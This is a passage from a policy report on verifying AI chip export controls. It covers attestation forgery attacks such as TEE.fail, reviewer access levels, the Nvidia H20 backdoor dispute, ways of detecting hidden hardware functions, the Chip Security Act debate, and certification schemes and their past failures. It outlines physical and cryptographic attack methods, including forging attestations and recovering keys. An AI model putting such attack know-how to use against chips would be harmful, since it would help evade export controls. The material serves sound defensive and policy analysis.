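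The scale also fits AI chips imperfectly. An attack that needs more than 100 samples gets at most nine extra points, which may be reasonable for cheap cards, but 100 AI chips cost about $3 million. On the other hand, ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, while a state laboratory could work on an attack for years. Evaluators may estimate how long an attack would take without carrying it out in full, but they cannot score an attack they never thought of. For sealed enclosures such as FlexHEG, a sister guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), may be a better starting point. It also scores the attacker's "window of opportunity", which is unlimited for the owner of a smuggled chip.

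### The 2025 attacks and the makers' replies

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the confidential-computing features of recent server processors from Intel and AMD. *Attestable Audit* (2026) reports that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to forge attestations. That counts as standard equipment on ENISA's scale, and a reseller could easily afford it.

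In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Both companies had stated this limit before the attack, and *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that such results confirm the decision to leave physical attacks outside the threat model. That is a fair answer to customers of a large cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and no obvious reason to attack its own servers, but it doesn't help a regulator when the suspect owns the server.

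Chip makers sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their stated threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released updates for it in December 2025. A regulator could make such updates a condition of an export licence, although an update cannot repair every hardware weakness.

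For export control, the research means that a signed report from a server's main processor is weak evidence if the server's owner wants to deceive the verifier. The research bears less directly on the AI chip, because the Intel and AMD notices concern server processors, not the private key inside an Nvidia GPU. A ping that the GPU signs with its own key could therefore remain reliable even if the server's processor is compromised. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote customer verifies the whole system through two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. If an owner can forge the processor's report, there is much less reason to believe claims about the software running on the server. A reviewer should therefore establish which key signs each statement in a compliance report.

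Later proposals try to keep the hardware out of the attacker's reach. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an ordinary attestation gives no evidence that the site prevents physical attacks, and proposes matching it with a second signature that ties the machine to a known cloud provider. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host with no incentive to cheat either side. Either arrangement might work for chips that a Malaysian company rents in a large American cloud company's data centre, but neither helps when the suspect is a small cloud company that owns its chips, unless it gives up physical control of them.

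### What a reviewer can conclude from each level of access

In black-box testing, a laboratory buys chips on the open market and tests them without the maker's help. It can load altered firmware to check that the chip rejects it, try to roll the firmware back to an older signed version, and replay old reports to the verifier. It can also attack the chip and score the result. A successful attack is strong evidence against the claim being tested, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence for it.

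Black-box testing can also reveal features that conflict. Nvidia's full confidential mode switches off the chip's performance counters because they could leak information about a customer's work. A maker that promises both confidential attestation and a meter based on those counters should have to demonstrate them running together. More complex behaviour is hard to study from outside. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe Nvidia's GPU confidential computing as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and they had to reconstruct how it works before assessing its security.

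A reviewer with the firmware's source code can look for mistakes that outside tests missed, such as a command that skips a signature check under rare conditions. But the maker could show the reviewer one version and install another. Reproducible builds address this by letting the reviewer compile the source code with the maker's tools and settings, which should produce a byte-for-byte identical file. If the file's fingerprint matches the one in the chip's signed report, the chip is reporting the code that the reviewer read. This check still relies on the root of trust to measure the firmware correctly.

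A maker may refuse to hand over its source code. *Attestable Audit* proposes running the build and the audit inside trusted execution environments, which would produce certificates without disclosing the developer's proprietary material. The proposal relies on a neutral host because a developer with physical access to the machine could forge the certificates.

A reviewer with access to the full design, including the circuit descriptions and the start-up code fixed in the chip, can trace every designed path to the private key and check whether a debugging function could expose it. The reviewer still has to attack real chips, because resistance to physical attack depends on how the maker lays out and manufactures the circuits. Checking that the finished chip matches the design is another problem, closely related to the search for hidden functions.

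| Reviewer's access | What the reviewer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased chips | The tested functions work, and certain attacks fail within a stated budget | Flaws and behaviour that no test triggered |
| Firmware source and a matching build | The chip reports firmware that the reviewer has read, and the review found no serious flaw in it | Flaws in the circuits and the fixed start-up code |
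| Full design and purchased chips | The design gives no known route to the private key, and samples resist attacks up to a stated score | Differences between the design and other finished chips, and new methods of attack |

Caliptra gives everyone much of the third level of access, since its circuit code, start-up code and firmware are public. The security company NCC Group assessed version 0.9 for Microsoft in 2023 and published the results in its *Public Report* (2023). But the open code covers only part of a finished chip. According to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022), the specification leaves out physical countermeasures, integration with the factory's own components and certification of tests after manufacture. Two chips could therefore contain identical Caliptra code and differ greatly in how well they resist the state laboratory.

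The Open Compute Project runs S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a review programme for proprietary firmware. One of its aims, according to the project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, is to reduce the competitive objections that keep companies from sharing source code with independent testers. The maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the viewpoint of NCC Group, which carries out such reviews.

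The reviewer begins with a threat model, writing one if the maker has none. Scope 1 covers flaws that could compromise a single component, Scope 2 adds interactions between components, and Scope 3 adds physical resilience, which may include hands-on attacks. In one recent review, NCC Group quickly showed that physical attacks on a device's secure boot were plausible. After a review, the maker fixes what it can and the reviewer retests. Each new firmware release needs a further review of the changes.

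A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail. To claim an endorsement, the maker must publish a short report, but that report may list unsolved problems. The maker decides whether to publish, so an unfavourable review can stay private. An endorsement that covers only Scopes 1 and 2 would provide little evidence that a chip can resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

BIS could still use the programme if it changed who controls the results. It could require a Scope 3 review with a threat model that treats the owner as the attacker, and require the reviewer to send BIS the full report, whatever the findings. The report should include the reviewed firmware's fingerprint so that BIS can compare it with the fingerprints that exported chips later sign.

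## Checking that a chip has no undisclosed functions

A regulator wants to know whether a chip's declared location check works, which a reviewer can test by running the check. A foreign buyer wants to know whether the chip does anything else, such as leaking data or shutting down on a command from abroad. To rule that out, the reviewer would have to show that no undisclosed function exists anywhere in the chip or its firmware.

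### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US government had lifted its block on H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit relevant materials. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

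The regulator's public notice, which TRT World (2025) quotes, relied on two pieces of evidence: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had reportedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Neither shows that the H20 had a backdoor, because the lawmakers were asking for a feature in future exports, and a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product. Even Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, was careful to discuss what would follow "if" the chips really had such risks, in CTILS's *Experts* (2025). The summons was not a finding of guilt either, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

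Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A few days later it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in shutdown feature would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post recommends "independent validation" as part of good security but includes no test report, source code or design document for the H20, leaving readers to rely on Nvidia's word and its commercial interest in being trusted.

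The regulator could have proved its case by publishing a message that switches off an H20 or makes it reveal its location, along with the firmware version, so that laboratories in other countries could repeat the test. Nvidia had no equivalent way to prove that the chip lacked such functions, but it could have narrowed the dispute by letting a reviewer acceptable to both sides see the firmware's source code, a list of every command the chip accepts from outside, and the names of everyone who can sign an update. The reviewer would then have needed to test chips from Chinese customers' servers, because Nvidia could have altered any samples it supplied.

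A chip that passes inspection could still gain an undisclosed function through a later firmware update. Nvidia showed that it was willing to restrict what its customers' cards could do when it limited cryptocurrency mining on them. Owners can refuse updates, but they then miss security fixes.

### Why passing every test is not proof

A laboratory that doesn't know what to look for cannot try every combination of conditions that might trigger an undisclosed function. If a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. If the number had 128 bits, a year of testing at that rate would cover about 1 in 10²² of the possibilities. The trigger could also be a date, a temperature or the chip's ten-thousandth restart.

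A buyer could instead record everything a server sends over the network for several months. An unexplained message to an unknown address would be a serious finding. The buyer would learn much less from finding no such message, because a shutdown function only needs to receive a command and may send nothing.

Reading the design is more informative, but it can also miss a deliberate weakness. The US government once endorsed a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. Its formulas were public, but whoever chose their two fixed constants could have kept a secret that made the numbers predictable. Nobody could tell from the constants whether such a secret existed. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG and the older encryption standard DES as cases where people suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of planting subtle weaknesses. They suggest requiring designers to justify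 every choice to reviewers from other countries, because a choice with no good technical reason would stand out.

Reviewers also have trouble telling a planted weakness from a mistake. Nvidia's post mentions Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let programs read data they should not see. Affected processors had been on sale for years before researchers disclosed the flaws in 2018. An attacker can use a flaw that nobody planned, so a buyer has reason to worry about accidental weaknesses as well as planted ones.

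Attestation does not solve this problem either, because Nvidia generates the reference values for approved firmware when it builds that firmware. The check should fail if someone else alters the firmware, but it would pass if Nvidia put a hidden function in the official version.

### Comparing a chip with its design

To review a chip's design, the buyer needs months of specialists' time, and the maker must reveal trade secrets. Commercial chips are also hard to review. Aarne and Petrie point out that makers often integrate security features tightly with other proprietary systems, and that they cut back on security testing to release new chips quickly. Even a perfect review cannot show whether the factory made the chip that the reviewers approved.

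A laboratory can check a finished chip for undisclosed functions by removing its layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and using software to compare the pictures with the maker's layout files. Without those files, the laboratory can only compare chips with each other, which would miss a function built into all of them.

Imaging a chip is slow because its features are small. An AI chip such as the H100 covers about 800 square millimetres. At 10 nanometres per pixel, which is coarse for a modern chip, one layer would take 8 trillion pixels. A microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would need about nine days per layer, or nearly four months for a dozen layers. The laboratory could divide the work among several microscopes or image only the most sensitive areas, such as the root of trust, but a hidden function might be outside those areas.

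Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling 1 chip in 1,000, so a laboratory would test 100 chips from a production run of 100,000. They would reserve the most expensive imaging for some of those. Destroying all 100 would waste about $3 million worth of chips, and imaging them all at the speed above would take one microscope about 30 years.

Ordinary images of a chip's wiring may not reveal the tiny amounts of impurities that affect how its transistors behave. They also do not show what firmware the chip will load or cover the rest of the server, where a separate management processor may be able to cut the power.

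The chips sampled for testing have to represent those the buyer receives. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that nobody could send an altered batch to a particular customer. This would have given Chinese buyers of the H20 little protection, because Nvidia made the whole model for their market, so a hidden function could have been in every H20 without putting other customers at risk.

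### Open designs, update logs and isolation

A buyer can look for hidden functions in an open design without the maker's permission. Aarne and Petrie give as examples Caliptra, OpenTitan (another root of trust) and seL4 (a small operating-system core). The developers of seL4 have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. Such a proof can rule out unwanted behaviour in a small, precisely specified component, which testing cannot do. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and nobody has produced one for a complete AI chip and its firmware.

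Open projects usually have small budgets, as Aarne and Petrie note, though governments could easily change that. The maker also has to give up some secrecy. It could limit this by opening only the parts that hold keys, accept updates and communicate with the outside world, but the buyer would still have to trust the maker about everything else.

A signed update log addresses the risk that a maker sends special firmware to a single customer. The maker publishes the fingerprint of every release in a public record that it can add to but not delete from. The owner's server installs an update only if its fingerprint is in the log. A secret version for one Chinese data centre would either fail to install or leave a permanent public trace. Running a log costs little compared with imaging, although waiting for reviewers to examine each new entry could delay urgent security fixes. The log shows that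 every customer has been offered the same firmware, but the firmware must still be examined separately to find out what it does.

A buyer can also limit the damage an undisclosed function could do by keeping the chips off the internet. A remote shutdown command cannot reach an isolated chip, though a function triggered by a date could still work. Isolation also blocks the timed replies that a location check needs. The June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act would let exporters use on-site audits instead, so a buyer who fears backdoors might prefer regular visits from inspectors to a permanent connection to Nvidia.

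### Inspection by parties that distrust each other

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem when inspectors bring a radiation detector to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. The host fears that the detector will record secrets about the weapon's design, while the inspectors fear that the host will tamper with the detector so that it always indicates a real warhead.

One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but displays only a red or green light. The two sides agree on the design and build several copies. They then choose at random which copy to use and which the inspectors may take away and dismantle, so anyone who tampers with a copy risks discovery. Britain and Norway developed such a barrier in a joint project that began in 2007.

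The parallel with warhead inspection fits a location check quite well. The chip is in effect the regulator's measuring device, installed in a building the regulator does not control. The regulator fears that the owner will tamper with the chip, and the owner fears that it will reveal more than its location. Both sides could agree on a short reply for the chip to send and on the code that produces it. Random selection is also easier with chips than with warheads, since a buyer has thousands of chips and may take some apart.

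An information barrier is much less useful for finding hidden functions in general. It can show its result with a single light because both sides have agreed what to measure. A reviewer looking for an unknown function needs to see as much of the design as possible, but the maker wants to keep the design secret. Arms control treaties also usually put similar duties on both sides, whereas export controls give China little reason to help. Even if joint inspection proved that the H20 had no hidden functions, China could still object to a location check that the United States had declared openly.

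Aarne and Petrie describe how countries could cooperate more closely on FlexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. In the most trusted option, rival countries would design the security parts together from the start, and each would send people to watch production. An international representative would have to approve any different design before the factory machines could make it, and a party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. This would take years of negotiation, require permanent staff in the factories, and expose manufacturing secrets that chip makers guard closely.

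Countries that cannot work together could each supply a security processor built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second set of parts might raise the added cost of security from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 chip. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Placing it inside several enclosures made by different countries might make that possible.

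If the device locks whenever the two processors disagree, either country can stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Duplication therefore protects against secret access but could give each side a kill switch, a weakness that matters for the H20 dispute.

### Does mandatory tracking make chips easier to attack?

Some opponents of the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argue that even a fully disclosed tracking feature would be dangerous because it gives attackers more places to try to get in. Makers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the feature might learn where American or allied governments keep sensitive systems. If the feature could also disable a chip, the attacker might shut down a hospital or a power network. The flaw could remain in older chips for years.

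Supporters reply that a location check can be very narrow. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a software update could extend the attestation that modern AI chips already support with timed replies, without letting anyone see the customer's data or shut down the chip. Nvidia's work supports this. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company's new location software would use the chips' existing confidential computing features.

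The table shows how well both arguments hold for the functions in the June 2026 draft and for the shutdown feature that opponents fear. The negotiated bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released may differ from that draft.

| Function | Is it new? | What it could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a random number | No, on chips that support attestation | Little, if the code can do nothing else |
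| Timing the reply | Yes, but the landmark server does it | A way to fake locations by taking over the server |
| Answering an outside server regularly | Yes, for chips that were previously offline | A permanent connection through which to look for flaws |
| Central record of locations and users | Yes, if Commerce creates one | A valuable list to steal |
| Stronger protection against tampering | Possibly, after a later assessment | Unknown flaws in new code or hardware |
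| Remote shutdown | Yes, but the draft does not direct Commerce to require it | The power to stop many chips at once |

The supporters are right that the signing function adds little, but they are less convincing about the network connection. A data centre can own chips that support attestation without letting an outside server contact them. Regular checks would require software that accepts messages from the internet, and a mistake in that software could expose more than the chip's location. The risk is probably small if the software only passes on a number and returns a signature, but reusing an existing key does not eliminate it.

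The stored records are a bigger concern. Under the June draft, Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require companies to supply the information, although the CAIS Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The U.S. House text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, so the law need not create a list of American military sites, but it could still create a list of allied ones.

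The opponents' strongest argument concerns remote shutdown, which the June draft does not require. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law was responding to an earlier Senate bill that directed the government to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. But the June draft does not prohibit kill switches either, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates its case when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which could lead it to consider again licences that stop a chip from working.

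Both sides also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data field that gave the government access, so they kept the encryption while locking the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly describes this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's method is closer to a smuggler faking a chip's location than to a hacker breaking into the chip. The CAIS Action Fund is right that a location check, unlike Clipper, would not let anyone read a customer's data, but Clipper is still a useful warning that users can find ways around a feature the government requires.

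Fleet Intelligence, the software that Nvidia now requires some customers to use, collects much more than a narrow check would need. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 items about each machine, including its public and private internet addresses, serial numbers and disks. The software also regularly reports clock speeds, temperatures and memory use. Nvidia collects these readings to help customers find faults, but over time they might reveal when a company is training a model. A buyer can check the software's published code but cannot inspect the chip's firmware in the same way.

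Fleet Intelligence also provides weaker evidence for older chips. It supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, but offers attestation only for the next two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit comes from the product rather than the chip.

Nvidia's distinction between good and bad features has also become harder to maintain. In August 2025 it argued that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Its Fleet Intelligence feature was largely optional until 30 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, but some cloud companies must now use it. It is still not a backdoor, because Nvidia discloses it.

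A buyer who accepts location checks could ask the maker for a separate program that only performs those checks. The maker would publish the code and the exact message formats, fix the length of the reply and give the owner a readable copy of everything sent. A laboratory could then send malformed messages to see whether the program does more than reject them. It should also examine the signatures, because some signing methods include a random value in which a chip could hide a few bits of data. If the method uses no fresh randomness, a chip should produce the same signature every time it signs the same message, so any difference would need an explanation.

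## What standards bodies and certification schemes can test

A small, separate location-check program would need only one thorough review if every buyer and regulator accepted the result. Certification schemes exist to make that possible. Several already cover the parts of a chip that hold keys and check firmware, but none covers the accuracy of a location estimate.

### Who writes, accredits, tests and certifies

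A working certification scheme involves four jobs: writing the standard, accrediting laboratories, testing products and issuing certificates. In FIPS 140-3, the US government's scheme for products that encrypt or sign data, NIST publishes the standard and accredits the laboratories, of which Lawlor (2025) counts 23 worldwide. According to NIST, the maker hires one of these laboratories, which tests the product and sends NIST a signed letter recommending approval. NIST and Canada's cybersecurity centre then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

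Three other schemes divide the work differently: Common Criteria (the international standard ISO/IEC 15408), its European Union version EUCC, and SESIP, a lighter method for connected devices.

| Job | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria and EUCC | SESIP | BIS rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | NIST, following ISO/IEC 19790 | ISO and the participating governments | GlobalPlatform | BIS |
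| Accredit laboratories | NIST's accreditation programme | National accreditation bodies | Accreditation and certification bodies | Nobody |
| Test | A laboratory the maker hires | A laboratory the maker hires | A laboratory the maker hires | A US-headquartered laboratory |
| Issue the certificate | NIST and its Canadian partner | National agencies or bodies they authorise | Private bodies such as TrustCB | The same laboratory |

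### What the certificates cover

A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a "cryptographic module", which may be a program, a whole device or a small part of a chip. A testing laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys at one of four levels. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond production-grade parts. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, such as a broken seal. At Level 3, a module with a cover or door must erase its keys when someone opens it. Level 4 requires protection against penetration from any direction and against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

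A certificate may cover only a small part of a product, and the product's name may not reveal this. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 includes Apple's key store, which Apple lists at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security, and a "crypto sub-chip" from the memory maker Kioxia. An AI chip maker could certify only the part of its chip that signs messages and truthfully advertise a "FIPS-certified" chip. None of the 174 modules that NIST displayed was from Nvidia, but eight more were hidden and the list omits finished certificates, so it does not show whether Nvidia has one.

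Common Criteria is more flexible. The maker writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them, and the laboratory checks the product against that list. Evaluation assurance levels, from 1 to 7, describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. A product can have a high level for a narrow claim, so a reviewer has to read the security target as well as the level. For chips, a separate rating for resistance to attack is more informative. Evaluators base it on the points system for time, skill and equipment.

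EUCC replaced EU countries' national Common Criteria schemes in February 2025. It groups the attack ratings into two levels, "substantial" and "high", and its certificates last at most five years. SESIP borrows from Common Criteria but starts with a short catalogue of functions, including proof of a device's identity, attestation of its firmware and secure updates. These functions are close to what a location check requires from a chip. SESIP's lowest level is a self-assessment by the maker, so a regulator can learn very little from a certificate that omits the level.

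### Time, money and the queue

Lawlor estimates that a typical Level 1 validation under FIPS 140-3 takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. Keyfactor, a security software company, gives 18 to 30 months from start to certificate in its *FIPS 140-3*. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives the same range and a cost of $200,000 or more, including fees, laboratory work and consultants. The longer estimates probably reflect preparation time and harder products. Cost is not a serious obstacle for AI chips, since $200,000 spread over 100,000 chips is $2 each.

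ABI Research also describes a wait of almost two years before NIST begins its review, but that figure looks out of date. The research project sec-certs keeps copies of NIST's queue. Its *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules on 24 July, and a later copy shows 217 on 10 August. By 24 November there were 182. Only 12 of the displayed modules were still waiting for a review to begin, and eight of those had joined that stage in the previous four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from the SK hynix group, had waited since 2025.

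The review still takes months, because NIST sends questions back to the laboratory and the maker. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that the company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May. Six months later, NIST still listed its status as resolving comments.

NIST shortened an earlier queue partly by lowering its standards. In 2024 it issued interim certificates that lasted two years instead of five and offered "reduced assurance" because the reviews were less rigorous, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* by the test laboratory atsec. A legal deadline that sent every AI chip maker to the same laboratories at once could create similar pressure to lower standards.

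Public price figures for the other schemes are scarcer because laboratories negotiate privately. Common Criteria evaluations of secure chips often take a year or more. SESIP limits the evaluator's time at its lower levels, so those evaluations can be much shorter.

### How much of a location claim a certificate could cover

| Part of the claim | Scheme that could cover it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
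| The chip signs correctly and hides its private key from other software | FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria | Whether the maker kept a copy of the key |
| The key resists an owner with a laboratory | Common Criteria or EUCC at the highest attack rating | Attacks that the evaluators did not think of |
| The chip reports its true identity and firmware | SESIP or Common Criteria | Whether the approved firmware has hidden functions |
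| The factory certifies only genuine chips | Common Criteria, partly, through site audits | Later changes at the factory |
| The landmark server protects its keys | FIPS 140-3 | Whether the server is where its operator claims |
| The distance is right and false alarms are rare | None | Everything |
| Nearly all chips reply, and BIS learns of those that do not | None | Everything |
| The chip's user may lawfully use it | None | Everything |

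The schemes leave out location accuracy because they certify products, and accuracy depends on internet routes and on servers owned by others. Two identical certified chips could have very different false alarm rates in Singapore and Hanoi.

The US Federal Communications Commission handled a similar problem in 2015, when it set accuracy limits for locating mobile phones that call emergency services. By 2021, carriers had to locate 80 percent of wireless calls either to within 50 metres or by a usable street address. An independently run test bed measured each technology's performance. Emergency callers want to be found, so the test bed did not need an attack team. Still, the example suggests that a numerical limit and a written test method can be enough to start with. A laboratory could then obtain accreditation for that method under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for test laboratories.

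### Writing a protection profile for identity and location

Under Common Criteria, a regulator or industry group can write a protection profile, a public document listing the security requirements that a class of products must meet. This stops each maker from choosing only the security claims that suit it. BIS and NIST might, for example, want a profile for exported AI chips that prove their identity and respond to location checks.

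The first step would be to define the profile's scope, which should cover the root of trust, the firmware, the update process and the program that signs replies. It should probably exclude the server's main processor, since an owner can forge some processors' reports with cheap equipment. The AI chip would therefore have to sign with its own key. Landmark servers have different operators and weaknesses, so they would need a companion profile.

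The threat model should name the chip's owner as the attacker. Copying text from an existing profile could easily undo this. The widely used profile for network devices, such as routers, assumes that the device is kept in a physically protected place. That is sensible for a bank's router, but in an export-control profile the same assumption would exclude attacks by a smuggler who has the chip. An export-control profile could instead specify two attackers, a reseller with a few thousand dollars' worth of tools and a state laboratory, and state how many chips each must be unable to copy in a month.

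For most of the requirements, the authors could use Common Criteria's standard catalogue, which has ready-made entries for signing data (FCS_COP.1) and resisting physical attack (FPT_PHP.3). It has none for a location reply, but the rules let authors define their own. One such requirement might read:

> No chip of this model shall sign a location challenge in less than 3 milliseconds, at any clock speed, voltage or temperature that its owner can set.

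The landmark server subtracts this minimum from the round trip, so an owner who overclocked the chip could make it appear closer than it is.

Each requirement then needs a test method that two laboratories would carry out in the same way. To test signing time, evaluators would cool the chip, run it at its fastest possible settings and record the shortest of many thousands of response times. To test identity, they would try to obtain a valid certificate for a key generated on an ordinary laptop. The location trials in real data centres would go in a separate document, with their own error limits and sample sizes, because Common Criteria evaluators have no standard way to score them.

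The group writing the profile should try out the test methods before publishing it. Three laboratories could each receive ten chips without being told that three have deliberate defects, such as firmware that accepts an old signed version. If one laboratory missed a defect that the others found, the group would need to rewrite the instructions or question that laboratory's competence. The trial could also show that the profile is impossible to meet. The first location checks may have to run on existing chips, and every chip on the market might fail a profile that required resistance to attack by a state laboratory. The group could set a lower level for existing chips and a higher one for new designs.

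They would also have to plan for revisions. The network-device profile first appeared in February 2015, with major new versions in May 2017 and late 2023. For export controls, a newly published attack should trigger a revision immediately, and the profile should set a date after which BIS no longer accepts old certificates.

### How long this would take

Germany's smart electricity meters are a useful comparison because the law required certified devices before a profile existed. The German government asked its cybersecurity agency for a profile in September 2010. The agency certified the final version in March 2014, and the first communication gateway passed certification in December 2018, more than eight years after the request. NIST took even longer to produce FIPS 140-3, starting its revision of the previous standard in 2005 and finishing in 2019.

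A determined effort on AI chips could go faster because it would involve few makers and could reuse existing requirements. A reasonable guess is 18 to 24 months for the profile and another 9 to 18 months for the first certificate. The table assumes that the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026 with its June deadlines intact, and that work on a profile starts in January 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from 8 December that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

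| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Commerce's report on mechanisms | July 2027 |
| Final rule for the first mechanisms | December 2027 |
| Profile ready, on the fast estimate | July 2028 to January 2029 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| First certified chip, on the fast estimate | April 2029 to July 2030 |
| Latest date to require mechanisms from that assessment | December 2030 |
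| First certified chip, at the German pace | April 2035 |

So the first rule cannot require a certificate against a new profile, but one could be ready in time for the stronger rule. For the first rule, Commerce could publish a location test method and accept reports from accredited laboratories. It could also ask makers for a FIPS 140-3 certificate covering the part of the chip that signs replies. A maker that started in early 2027 might have a Level 1 certificate by early 2028, although Level 1 would give almost no assurance against an owner who opens the chip.

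Funding for any of this is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the House committee's version of the bill would need ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million over 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports, but not a laboratory programme.

### Has anyone started a standard?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any standards body had begun a standard for export-control features in chips. The bill that became the centre of this debate, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required Commerce "to issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, according to its long title. The June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives requires extensive consultation with experts but assigns no role to NIST, laboratories or certification bodies.

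In December 2024, CNAS proposed that NIST work with industry, the professional engineering body IEEE and ISO to collect existing standards, identify gaps in how they apply to hardware-enabled mechanisms, and produce a common reference for regulation. CNAS named FIPS 140-3, the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. reviews and Caliptra as starting points. This approach is sensible for keys and firmware, where most of the text already exists. Much less exists for location accuracy, so somebody would have to write that test from scratch. Ruiloba Portilla has made a small start on reviewing existing standards, as groundwork for minimum requirements on verifiable AI hardware, but this was a mentored research project without the backing of a standards body.

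NIST's *Hardware Security* page, last updated in September 2025, lists related projects, but none concerns export controls. NIST plans a secure development framework for semiconductors, a public collection of flawed chip designs for testing security tools, and ways to estimate, before a chip is manufactured, how much its power use will reveal about its secrets. Measuring this accurately now requires a finished chip and millions of recordings of its power use.

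In 2015, however, NIST published a proof of concept for "trusted geolocation" in cloud computing, meant for customers who wanted their data to stay in a particular country. The data centre's operator recorded a location label for each server, and a security chip protected the label from later changes. A remote customer could confirm the label, but it would stay the same if someone moved the server, so timed replies are more useful against smugglers.

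### Three failures that passed certification

In October 2017 researchers led by Matus Nemec at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published a flaw in a software library that the German chip maker Infineon had supplied with its security chips since at least 2012. Some of these chips had both FIPS and Common Criteria certificates. The library created keys for RSA, a widely used signature method that relies on two secret prime numbers. To save time, it built every prime from a formula:

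> prime = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number, the product of many small primes, so only k and a are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together contain only about 99 bits of uncertainty. The researchers estimated that an attacker could compute a private key of the common 2,048-bit length from its public key, without access to the chip, for at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

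The evaluators had examined how well the chips protected their keys, but the weakness was in how the library generated them. Common Criteria expressly does not cover the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms. Regulators should therefore check whether a certificate covers every step their own claims depend on, including key generation. The researchers could recognise a weak key in about a millisecond from the public key alone, so BIS could also check every exported chip for weak keys itself if it had a register of their public keys.

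Infineon's second flaw was a leak. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed how to extract keys from Infineon chips inside popular YubiKey login devices. The chips used ECDSA, a signature method also common in attestation. For every signature the chip picks a secret number k and calculates

> s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

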